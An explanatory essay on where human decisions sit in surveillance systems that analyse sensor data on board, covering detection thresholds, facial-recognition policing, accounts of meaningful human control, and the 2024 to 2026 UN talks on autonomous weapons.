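# Human decisions and human oversight in surveillance systems that process sensor data on board

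## Onboard processing and the places a person can occupy in it

Onboard processing is the analysis of sensor data on the device that collects it, before the device sends anything to a person or a ground station. Patrol drones used to transmit their video to a person at a screen, who did all the analysis. Many drones now carry a small computer that runs recognition software in flight and instead transmits a short message, which might report a probable boat, its position, the software's confidence and perhaps a cropped picture. Ships, border sensors and police cameras work in similar ways, and software on some satellites discards images or re-points the instrument before anyone on the ground has seen any data.

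The operator therefore starts from the software's results. "Operator" here means the person who watches, confirms, rejects or stops what such a system does. Whether the operator can decide responsibly depends a good deal on which choices are still open when the results arrive.

### From measurement to action

Military intelligence staffs have long divided their work into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. People traditionally did all five, as Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, recalls. For software that works on live data a finer division helps. The sensor chain has six steps:

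1. Detect. Raw measurements go in: pixels, radar echoes, sound. Out comes a list of places where something seems to stand out from the background, each with a score.
2. Classify. A detection goes in and comes out with a label from a fixed list, such as boat, bird or person, and a confidence.
3. Track. Detections from successive moments go in. The software joins those that seem to belong to one object, and out comes a path with a speed and a heading.
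4. Identify. A track or a clear image goes in, together with something to compare it with, such as a ship register or a set of photographs. Out comes a claim that this is one particular vessel or person.
5. Prioritise. Everything found so far goes in, and a shorter, ordered set comes out. The items that the software presents to a person are alerts.
6. Act. An alert or a track goes in, and something happens in the world: a patrol boat sails, an officer stops a passer-by, an interceptor launches.

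Real systems skip steps and loop back. Face recognition, for example, goes almost straight from detection to identification. The action a system takes is often another measurement. Lockheed Martin (2025) described a demonstration in which onboard software classified maritime targets in radar images and then re-tasked the radar in real time based on what it had detected.

Detection software usually computes a score for each signal and reports a detection when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. Raising this detection threshold reduces false alarms (detections where there is nothing of interest) but increases misses (failures to detect something that is there). Lowering it does the reverse. In a system that looks for boats, for example, no threshold eliminates both errors if wave crests sometimes get the same score as boats.

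Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the people whose faces the system processes should, in most circumstances, set off a false alert. Suppose 20,000 people walk past, five of them on the list of wanted people, and the system catches 90 per cent of those listed (a figure the policy uses to explain its hit rate, not a test result). At a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator would see about 20 false alerts and four or five true ones. Most alerts would be false because nearly everyone walking past is not on the list. The operator does not see the misses, so to measure the hit rate the force has to put its own staff on a test list, send them past the camera and count how often an alert follows.

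### Why the analysis moves on board

The most obvious reason to process sensor data on board is that video files are large and radio links have limited bandwidth. The British government's guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* describes sensors that analyse raw data locally and transmit only short summaries, such as tracks and classifications. SAPIENT is an open standard from the Ministry of Defence for networking sensors with the devices that act on their findings.

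Sending data away for analysis also takes time. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes an effort with the US Navy to move data processing for the Aegis combat system onto the ship, so that the system can update almost at once. An enemy can also jam the data link, and weather or distance can break it. A drone that needs a distant computer to interpret its pictures is of little use without that link. Naval Aviation News (2025) describes the same logic in flight control, where software on an uncrewed aircraft uses onboard processing to plan routes and manoeuvres without remote input.

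Transmitting raw video drains a battery, but so does processing it on board, and on a drone the power used by the processor shortens the flight. Telling a small vessel from foam or reflections can take more computing than small drones usually have, according to MarineLink's *TEKEVER Develops Vessel Tracking for Small UAS*. A designer may then shrink the software or analyse fewer frames, and either change can affect what the drone finds.

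Privacy also matters on city streets. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on London's facial recognition policy, describes a system that automatically and immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and blurs unmatched faces in the pictures officers see. Nobody can leak or reuse deleted data. Deletion also removes much of what an investigator would need to find a missed match, though British Transport Police keep the ordinary camera footage for up to 31 days.

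The last reason is that a person's attention is limited. Thomas's slides from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, *SAPIENT for Multi-Object Tracking and Decentralised Processing*, list the problems with the older arrangement: raw data arrives continuously, vigilance declines over time, and there are too few operators for the number of screens. Under the new arrangement, the analyst receives information instead of raw data and is separated from the individual sensors.

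Reading the software's results is easier than watching raw video, but the reader can notice only what the software has a label for, and will miss things nobody asked about, such as a boat riding oddly low in the water. Schaffner similarly argued that automation suits narrow questions, such as whether there is a vehicle at a certain spot, and suits open ones badly, such as what is going on there. He concluded that surveillance from drone video needs people throughout. Recognition software has improved enormously since 2016, and commercial products now do part of what he reserved for humans, but his distinction still seems right. Software can be given the task of finding a small boat in a frame with some confidence, but judging whether the people in it are in trouble is much harder.

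How much the operator loses depends on what the messages contain. Marshall, Faulkner and Mann (2023), in *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, specify a detection report that carries the sensor's identity, the time, a number for the object and its location. Confidence, track, class and a link to a snapshot come along if the sensor can supply them. The specification accepts that an operator may need an image to respond properly to an alert, yet it does not oblige every sensor to provide one. (A British Standard, BSI Flex 335, has since replaced the 2023 document, so details may have changed.)

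### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval, on the loop when the system acts unless they stop it, and out of the loop when the system acts and no one can intervene. Schaffner, drawing on a 2015 weapons review by Scharre and Horowitz, reports that most weapons then in service kept a person in the loop. The on-the-loop modes defended bases and vehicles against salvos of missiles or rockets that arrived too fast for anyone to approve each interception.

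People often apply these labels to whole systems. They fit single steps better, and SAPIENT shows why. According to the government guidance, the Ministry of Defence has adopted it as the standard for countering drones, and SAPIENT equipment helped to protect the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague. In the 2023 specification each sensor does its own detecting and sends reports to a central decision-making module, which is also software. The module combines the reports, works out whether to raise an alert to the operator, and sends instructions back to the sensors. Most of those instructions involve no person. They include:

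- look at this location;
- ignore all detections in that region;
- confirm what another sensor has found;
- adjust your thresholds, because your false alarm rate is too high.

sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) explains that, within such instructions, the sensors also set their own direction and zoom. The operator is normally out of the loop for all of this. For an effector, a device such as a jammer that acts on the target, the specification gives the operator a channel for overriding the module, because a human in the loop may be necessary there. The specification leaves it to whoever configures a given system to decide whether it must wait for the operator or only let the operator interrupt.

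In the same document, a sensor may have to request permission from the decision-making module before it changes mode. The module may send back a refusal with an instruction to try again in ten seconds. A casual reader could mistake this exchange for a person in the loop.

Even a real person in the loop may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator who approves the next alert because the last fifty were right is still formally in the loop.

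### A small boat and a face in the crowd

A drone patrolling a stretch of sea might flag small boats for an operator on shore. This example is a composite, but it is close to equipment on the market. Shephard Media's *WDS 2022* (2022) reported that a sensor for the Tekever AR5, a maritime surveillance drone, detects small targets automatically, and the operator then recognises and validates them.

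In February 2026, British Transport Police began a pilot of railway station cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police are looking for. Under the force's policy for the pilot, staff load the pictures from an encrypted USB device, and a private access point on site connects the system to officers' mobile devices. This suggests that the matching happens beside the camera rather than in a distant data centre, though the policy does not say so explicitly.

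The table covers the camera and the drone from the first setting to the final action. The camera column follows the British Transport Police policy, and the drone column shows a plausible configuration.

| Choice | Drone and boat | Camera and face |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | A mission planner picks the area; onboard software points the camera within it | A superintendent (an inspector if it is urgent) authorises the deployment; staff place the camera |
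| What to look for | The supplier fixes the list of classes | Police staff compile the watchlist; the head of intelligence or a deputy approves it |
| Which data to analyse | Settings for frame rate and resolution | A setting for faces per frame, and a check on image quality |
| Whether anything is there | The detection threshold | The face-finding software |
| What kind of thing it is | The classifier: boat, foam or bird | No separate choice, since every usable face goes forward |
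| Whether it is the same thing as a moment ago | A tracking rule, which may drop brief sightings | Little or no role |
| Which one it is | Software compares the position with ships' transponder signals, or the operator studies the picture | Software computes a similarity score for each watchlist image |
| Whether to tell a person | A ranking rule and a cut-off | The match threshold; below it the software deletes the biometric data |
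| Whether the software is right | The operator | The operator and an engagement officer compare the two images |
| What to do | The operator or a commander sends the drone closer, calls a patrol vessel or does nothing | The engagement officer decides whether to approach, and then whether to question, arrest or let go |

The drone's column shows what happens to a boat that the camera records. People chose the area, the classes and the thresholds, perhaps months earlier and without this particular boat in mind. Those settings determine nearly everything that happens to the boat between the recording and the alert. If the boat scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.50, the system raises no alert, so the steps in the last rows of the table do not occur and no operator decides to dismiss the boat.

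Under the process set out in the police policy, a person always decides whether to engage with someone the system has matched, and an alert alone cannot justify an arrest. But the setting for how many faces the software processes per frame also affects who can be stopped. A typical camera has enough resolution for three or four people side by side. If an engineer sets the number too high, the software can fall behind and skip footage to catch up, and people on the watchlist may pass without an alert. Whoever changes the setting probably won't think of it as a decision about anyone.

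The human decisions also come in a series. Written evidence to the UK Parliament describes an officer who judges first whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage, and then what action to take. Different people in different places may make these decisions. London's Metropolitan Police, which used to mount its cameras in specialist vans, plans to put them on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly reports that officers will monitor these cameras remotely, with colleagues on the street during each deployment.

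Shaun Thompson went through such a series near London Bridge station in February 2024. The software had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted he was the man on the list but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Officers were in the loop at each of those points. Automation bias only partly explains the episode, because the officers doubted the match and the alert still left Thompson having to prove that he was someone else.

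## The conditions that make a human decision responsible

Shaun Thompson's case showed that having a person in the loop does not guarantee a responsible decision. Most of the writing on what else is needed comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The central phrase in that debate is "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand a system well enough, and have enough time and power over it, to be answerable for what it does. Article 36 (2016), the British organisation that coined the phrase in 2013, offers it as a way to structure the discussion rather than as its conclusion.

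Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Even people who support the phrase "meaningful human control" differ over what the control has to consist of.

### What the main accounts demand

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, started from two premises. Nearly everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, with no grasp of what is going on, does not really control the weapon. To say what more the button-presser would need, they proposed four elements:

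- technology that behaves predictably, seldom fails, and is open enough for its users to understand;
- accurate information about the goal, the technology and the surroundings;
- human action at the right time, with some way to intervene afterwards;
- people who answer for the result.

Article 36, which Moyes runs, discusses predictability further in its own paper for the same meeting. Predictability depends on the place as well as the technology, since a weapon that reacts to the heat of large engines may be predictable in an empty desert but not on a road full of lorries. Article 36 therefore argues that a system running over a larger area or for a longer time is under less control, other things being equal, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change. It accepts that a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area of land, which slightly favours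 maritime drones.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) took the opposite approach, starting from weapons already in use. They were responding partly to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of robotic weapons, which in 2014 demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone.

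Their own test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and knows about the target only through sensors and computers. They still count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without any information about what the press does. From such cases they draw three requirements: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done their part to let operators control the weapon effectively.

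Existing practice will tend to meet a standard that was built from it. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as a merit, since states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy. That is a sensible diplomatic argument, but it is less relevant to responsibility. In a footnote, they themselves cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real example of the worry that nobody is accountable for a machine's error.

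Philosophers approached the problem through the theory of free will. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adopts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this account to decision processes that include machines and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

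The first condition is called tracking. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. Similarly, a system tracks human reasons if a change in those reasons, or in the facts behind them, would change its behavior. If a commander would hold fire because children are at the target, the system has to detect children when they are there, avoid false detections when they are not, and act accordingly.

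Good results do not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but it relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The decision that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but chose earlier to drink, knowing they would drive home.

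The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will take care of how it is used, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends misuse, but no individual meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties to design for, because the instruction to "respond to the relevant reasons" is hard for engineers to apply. Designers should specify where the system should and should not operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. People and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their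 ability. Every action of the system should be traceable to identifiable human decisions, which requires a record of choices made in design and policy as well as in use.

The rule about responsibility, authority and ability is probably the most useful part of the paper for judging a real system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply it to a driver who has the final say over a self-driving car but has lost track of the road, and to a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs the software's recommendations. Both have formal authority but lack the ability to use it, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible.

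In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish describe human control as beginning with regulation and the choice of training data and continuing through testing, operating rules, staff training and the reporting of failures. The Ministry of Defence sponsored the work, but it is not ministry policy. Boardman and McNeish use six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. They also discuss "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb the blame.

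### What the accounts share, and where they conflict

The accounts use different vocabularies, but a common list of conditions emerges without much forcing:

1. Information. The person knows enough about the situation, including what surrounds the thing the system has found and what the action is for.
2. Understanding. The person knows what the system can and cannot do, well enough to expect its mistakes.
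3. Time. The person can take in the information, think and act before events settle the matter.
4. Authority. The rules, and the people who enforce them, leave the person free to decide either way.
5. Power to change the outcome. What the person decides makes a difference to what happens.
6. Answerability. The person knows that others will hold them responsible, and others can connect the outcome with the decision.

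Accounts differ in the weight they give each condition. Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, a system could in principle leave its operator no time and still be under human control, if it responded to the reasons of the people who designed and deployed it and one of them met the tracing condition.

That possibility leads to the largest disagreement, which is over whether humans exercise control at the moment of action or through design and command. Some legal and ethical writers, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon.

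Roff and Moyes take a position close to Asaro's. They argue that a general who approves a campaign has not judged each attack within it, and that a weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They worry that people will stretch the word "attack" until a single approval covers dozens of strikes that nobody has assessed. But they concede that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time those strikes may be. Their rule therefore gives designers only a rough limit on what one approval can cover.

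The other side can point to the on-the-loop defences against missiles and rockets, which Horowitz and Scharre counted in at least 30 countries. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes the limits that operators set on these weapons, including the speed and angle of approach of targets. A friendly aircraft that falls within those limits also becomes a target. Schraagen also disputes the idea that a lone operator decides. Hundreds of people can spend months choosing targets, and the drone pilots in Afghanistan who drew so much attention were often striking targets that someone else had designated.

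A person cannot always control a system while it is operating because, as Boardman and McNeish note, an enemy can cut the link, events can move too fast, or one person may have too many systems to watch. Control beforehand may then be the only kind available, and the planners have to foresee the moral and legal complications that a person on the spot would have noticed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between Asaro's and Roorda's, and it seems broadly right. They agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in space and time. But they deny that following the current procedure is enough, because a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh, from the weapon's range and accuracy to the chance that an enemy has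 tampered with its software.

Surveillance strengthens the case for a mixed answer, because a drone operator cannot make up for a badly set detection threshold, and the engineer who set it cannot judge a particular boat that the drone detects later. Each choice has to meet the conditions while it can still be changed, and a conscientious decision at one stage does not make up for a careless one at another.

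The accounts also differ over whether several people can meet the conditions together. Horowitz and Scharre say they can. In their account, a pilot may rely on colleagues who chose the target, and each person answers for their own part. Article 36 wants one informed judgement to combine the information about goal, technology and surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an individual who both understands the system and knows that they will answer for it. On a drone patrol, the supplier knows what the software tends to miss, the mission planner knows the area, and the operator sees the picture. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this if each knew enough for their own part. The stricter view suits onboard processing better, because when knowledge is divided this way, a missed boat can be nobody's fault.

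Researchers also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, even though the commander is plainly guilty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a contrary argument that a system must respond to the reasons that really count, not merely to those that move the person in charge. Veluwenkamp (2022) wrote *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* to help designers apply the concept, and the first of the paper's two parts clears up an ambiguity in it.

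The dispute matters in practice when a person's immediate instructions conflict with their larger purposes. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system can track the nearer reasons perfectly and fail to track the more distant ones. For example, a coastguard focusing on smugglers this month might set its drone to look for fast boats. If the drone then ignores a slow, overloaded dinghy, it has followed its instructions but failed to serve the coastguard's basic purpose of saving lives at sea.

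### Why the conditions resist measurement

An organisation that buys a surveillance drone needs contract terms that an inspector can check, and "understanding" alone is not enough. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test for weapons with three factors: time, geography and discernment. A rule could limit hours and square kilometres, but discernment is much harder to quantify, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in the whole subject. Roff and Moyes anticipated this problem, writing that it may be hard to specify in detail how much of each element is sufficient, and that where to draw the line is in the end a political choice. A decade of further work has not solved it, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a theory one can act on.

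The patrol drone from the earlier example shows what goes wrong. It is night, and one operator on shore is on duty. The software flags a small boat with a confidence of 0.8 and sends a cropped picture. Suppose the contract sets a measurable target for each of the six conditions, and the system meets every one. (All the figures are invented.)

To keep the operator informed, the contract requires every alert to include a picture. The picture in this alert clearly shows a hull and four people, but just outside the crop is an upturned dinghy, for which the software has no label. The alert meets this requirement, yet the operator doesn't know about the dinghy, which is the most important fact about the scene.

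The target for understanding is forty hours of training, which the operator spent learning the console and watching footage of boats under way. Suppose the classifier has learned to look for the white wake behind a boat, much as the wolf classifier learned to look for snow. It will score very well on that footage but do badly on a boat whose engine has died, which is the boat most likely to need help. An operator who has never heard of this weakness will assume there are no boats whenever the classifier detects none.

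Sixty seconds is probably ample time to consider an alert about a single boat. It may not be enough if three alerts arrive together, which leaves twenty seconds each, or if a weak link takes fifty seconds to deliver the picture. There is also no general minimum time for a decision. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who decides in seconds and, in their view, is in control, because training and knowledge of the weapon have prepared the pilot for that decision. Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake.

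An operator can have the final say over an alert and still be under pressure to dismiss it. Authority may seem the easiest condition to verify, since an inspector can confirm it by reading the operating procedure. But the same procedure might require a written explanation whenever a patrol vessel goes out and finds nothing, and none when the operator dismisses an alert. An operator who is unsure what the picture shows then has a strong reason not to send the vessel.

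A rejection rate records how often an operator disagreed with the software, but not whether the disagreement was useful. An inspector who suspects that operators approve everything might ask for a rejection rate of at least 10 per cent. An operator could reject 30 per cent of detections, all of them gulls and patches of foam that anyone would have rejected, and still follow the software's score on every doubtful boat. If the drone also turns towards anything scoring above 0.7 before the operator replies, then by the time a rejection arrives it has already left its search area and burned the fuel. A low rejection rate is not proof of a problem either, because the software may usually be right.

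Logging a name and a time for every decision is meant to make people answerable. If the operator dismisses the boat at 02:14 and it later sinks, investigators can find the operator's name within minutes. They won't find the names of the engineer who set the crop size or the manager who approved the training footage, neither of whom thought they were deciding anything about a boat in distress. This is why Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace an outcome back to all the decisions behind it, and want each person to know, while deciding, that the decision carries moral weight. A log with only the operator's name meets the first requirement in part and the second not at all. It can even make matters worse by turning the operator into what Boardman and McNeish, borrowing a phrase, call a "moral crumple zone".

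Better targets would help with some of this. The contract could require a wider picture, or footage of drifting boats. But each of the six conditions depends on how a person, a system and a situation fit together, and each target measures only one part of that fit. Forty hours may be plenty for a calm sea and an experienced sailor. The conditions also conflict, since a wider picture informs the operator better but takes longer to send and study.

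Tracking poses a further difficulty because it concerns what would have happened in different circumstances, while logs record only what did happen. A year of uneventful patrols is weak evidence about how the drone and its operator would respond to a sinking boat, because they may not have encountered one.

The numbers are still worth collecting, mainly as warnings. If alerts arrive without pictures, or an operator gets two seconds to judge an unfamiliar image, something is very probably wrong, and that is clear without a theory of responsibility. A passing result deserves less confidence than a failing one, and the fighter pilot example suggests that even a failing result should be checked.

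To find out whether a system responds to a particular reason, someone has to vary that reason and see what changes. A coastguard could take pairs of recorded scenes that differ in only one respect that ought to matter, such as whether the boat is riding low or whether the people aboard are waving, run them through the onboard software, and show the resulting alerts to operators. If the alerts and the operators' orders are the same for both scenes, the system is not responding to that difference. The test would cover only the differences that someone had thought to include.

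## What military and civilian rules require of the human

Most legal rules require only one or two of the six conditions of a responsible decision, such as the power to stop a system or a check by a second person, and leave the rest to whoever buys or runs the equipment. Military rules on autonomy cover a weapon's use of force, and most civilian rules cover decisions about an identifiable person, so a drone that only looks for boats may fall outside both.

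### The United Nations text up to December 2025

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts drafted a "set of elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement whose legal form was still undecided. The group works by consensus among the member states, so any one of them can block a phrase. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft, known as the "rolling text", between rounds of talks.

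Campaigners wanted this text to require meaningful human control, but the July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36 treated the two phrases as equivalent in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). It also welcomed a sentence under which a weapon that needs only nominal human input after activation would still count as autonomous. The rules would therefore have covered a weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, an example from Horowitz and Scharre. That sentence was gone by December 2025. The later text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", so a state could argue that a token click is an intervention.

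In 2025 the wording became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the Chair asked delegations whether this phrase allowed for indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target. Asaro and Roorda had disagreed over much the same question.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records what the group had provisionally agreed by then. It ties human judgement and control to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Under that law attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. To ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control, states should take measures that include these:

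- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with regard for ethics.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning while it operates.
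- Someone can deactivate the weapon in good time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Other paragraphs deal with understanding. States should test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators, give them an interface they can understand, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

The December text is fairly strong on two of the six conditions, understanding and answerability, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but it is weaker on power over the outcome. The deactivation measure joins its two halves with "and/or", so a weapon that disables itself after an hour could satisfy it even if no person could stop the weapon during that hour. The text also doesn't set a minimum time for a person to decide or require a person to approve each target, and it tells commanders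 what to limit without giving figures.

### Why the words changed places

In the group's last week, in late August and early September 2026, delegates argued over whether to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the main arguments, although the UN's transcripts of these sessions are machine-generated and unofficial, and the drafts were changing daily.

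Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggests that someone controls the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom added that control by individual humans is only part of the controls an armed force applies to its people and equipment.

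Pakistan replied that if the word "human" qualifies only judgement, a reader may conclude that a machine can do the controlling. It also wanted judgement to come first, because people must work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Norway also disliked the new order but was willing to accept it if the surrounding paragraphs made clear that humans apply their judgements to the system.

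The dispute was about substance as well as word order. One draft sentence allowed humans to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would be lawful. Norway read this as implying that a determination before activation is always enough. Its delegate accepted that it sometimes is, but said that the law also requires constant care during an attack and that circumstances can change. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the sentence by making a prediction in good faith, without having any capacity to constrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished diligence, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

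Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal meant someone must be able to apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires one, not that someone must control it constantly.

Norway's answer is convincing within its limits. But for a weapon that finishes its task in four seconds, it relies almost entirely on the decision to switch the weapon on and on what the commander knew about the airspace at the time. A weapon that loiters for six hours is different because a fishing fleet could arrive in that time, and somebody could reconsider the decision.

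The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, told delegates that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC therefore opposed treating the measures for limiting those effects as optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted the text to call them possible tools.

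By this stage the Chair's draft no longer mentioned a limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to remain consistent with the commander's intent if it needs fresh authorisation after a certain number of engagements. Roff and Moyes had a similar concern, that a single approval might extend to dozens of strikes.

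### What the adopted report kept and lost

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A few days later, the Chair summarised it for the states preparing the treaty's review conference. According to the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes a requirement for control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them, and sets out related measures.

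The December text called on states to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, but the revised draft would require only that its use and effects can be understood. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair explained the change by saying that an understanding is difficult to ensure. His later summary of the adopted report also uses "can be". This small change matters a great deal for onboard software, because an interface and a manual might meet the requirement even if the operator on duty has never grasped what the software tends to miss. A state can more easily show that it supplied a manual than that the operator understood the software, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone to be in a position to understand, and a manual alone seldom achieves that.

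Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a longer list of what was removed: references to design, development and ethical considerations, and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria's delegate, who also wanted a treaty but had joined the consensus, likewise complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

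Some of the deleted words may have been hard to keep because engineers and lawyers use them differently. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. That standard would have been workable. A coastguard officer, for example, needs to know that a neural network's score drops when a boat has no wake, but not how the network computes the score. Because the text has no such standard, each state can decide how opaque a weapon may be.

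Human Rights Watch also reports that the adopted text narrows the relevant law to international humanitarian law. The Chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States proposed similar wording, Norway took it to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. States will probably continue to disagree about which law is relevant.

### Why capability matters

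Which weapons the rules cover depends on the definition. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to its whole description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The purpose for which a manufacturer designed the system and the system's primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered and rejected proposals to include them.

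Suppose an interceptor drone can be set to wait for approval of each target, attack unless the operator objects, or attack without consulting anyone. Under the capability test, it counts as an autonomous weapon in all three settings because it is able to attack without consulting anyone. If the classification depended on use, it would change with the setting. If it depended on purpose, the manufacturer could avoid it by marketing the drone as an aid to operators while keeping the fully autonomous setting in reserve. The capability test suits onboard processing because a software update may be enough to turn a system that recommends targets into one that attacks them.

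The same test covers many weapons, including existing air defences that can fire on their own, but being covered does not make a weapon unlawful. Some states may have found it easier to accept such a broad description because it carried only modest obligations.

The Chair also defined "specific group of targets", an expression that the description treats separately and that could have become a loophole. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that chooses targets from within a class remains covered. For a maritime drone, "those three boats" would be a specific group, while "any small fast boat in this area" would be a class, even though a human wrote the phrase and drew the area on a map.

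An unarmed patrol drone is outside the description, which requires at least one weapon. But the December text refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so a network in which one sensor finds an object, central software ranks it and an interceptor attacks it could count as a single system, even though the sensor is unarmed. Under this reading, someone who adjusts the sensor's detection threshold is adjusting part of an autonomous weapon.

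Türkiye then had its own reading entered in the record of the same meeting. Its delegate said Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. Under Türkiye's reading, the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and the paragraph on mission parameters does not prevent autonomous functions that a human has authorised beforehand, including navigation and self-protection.

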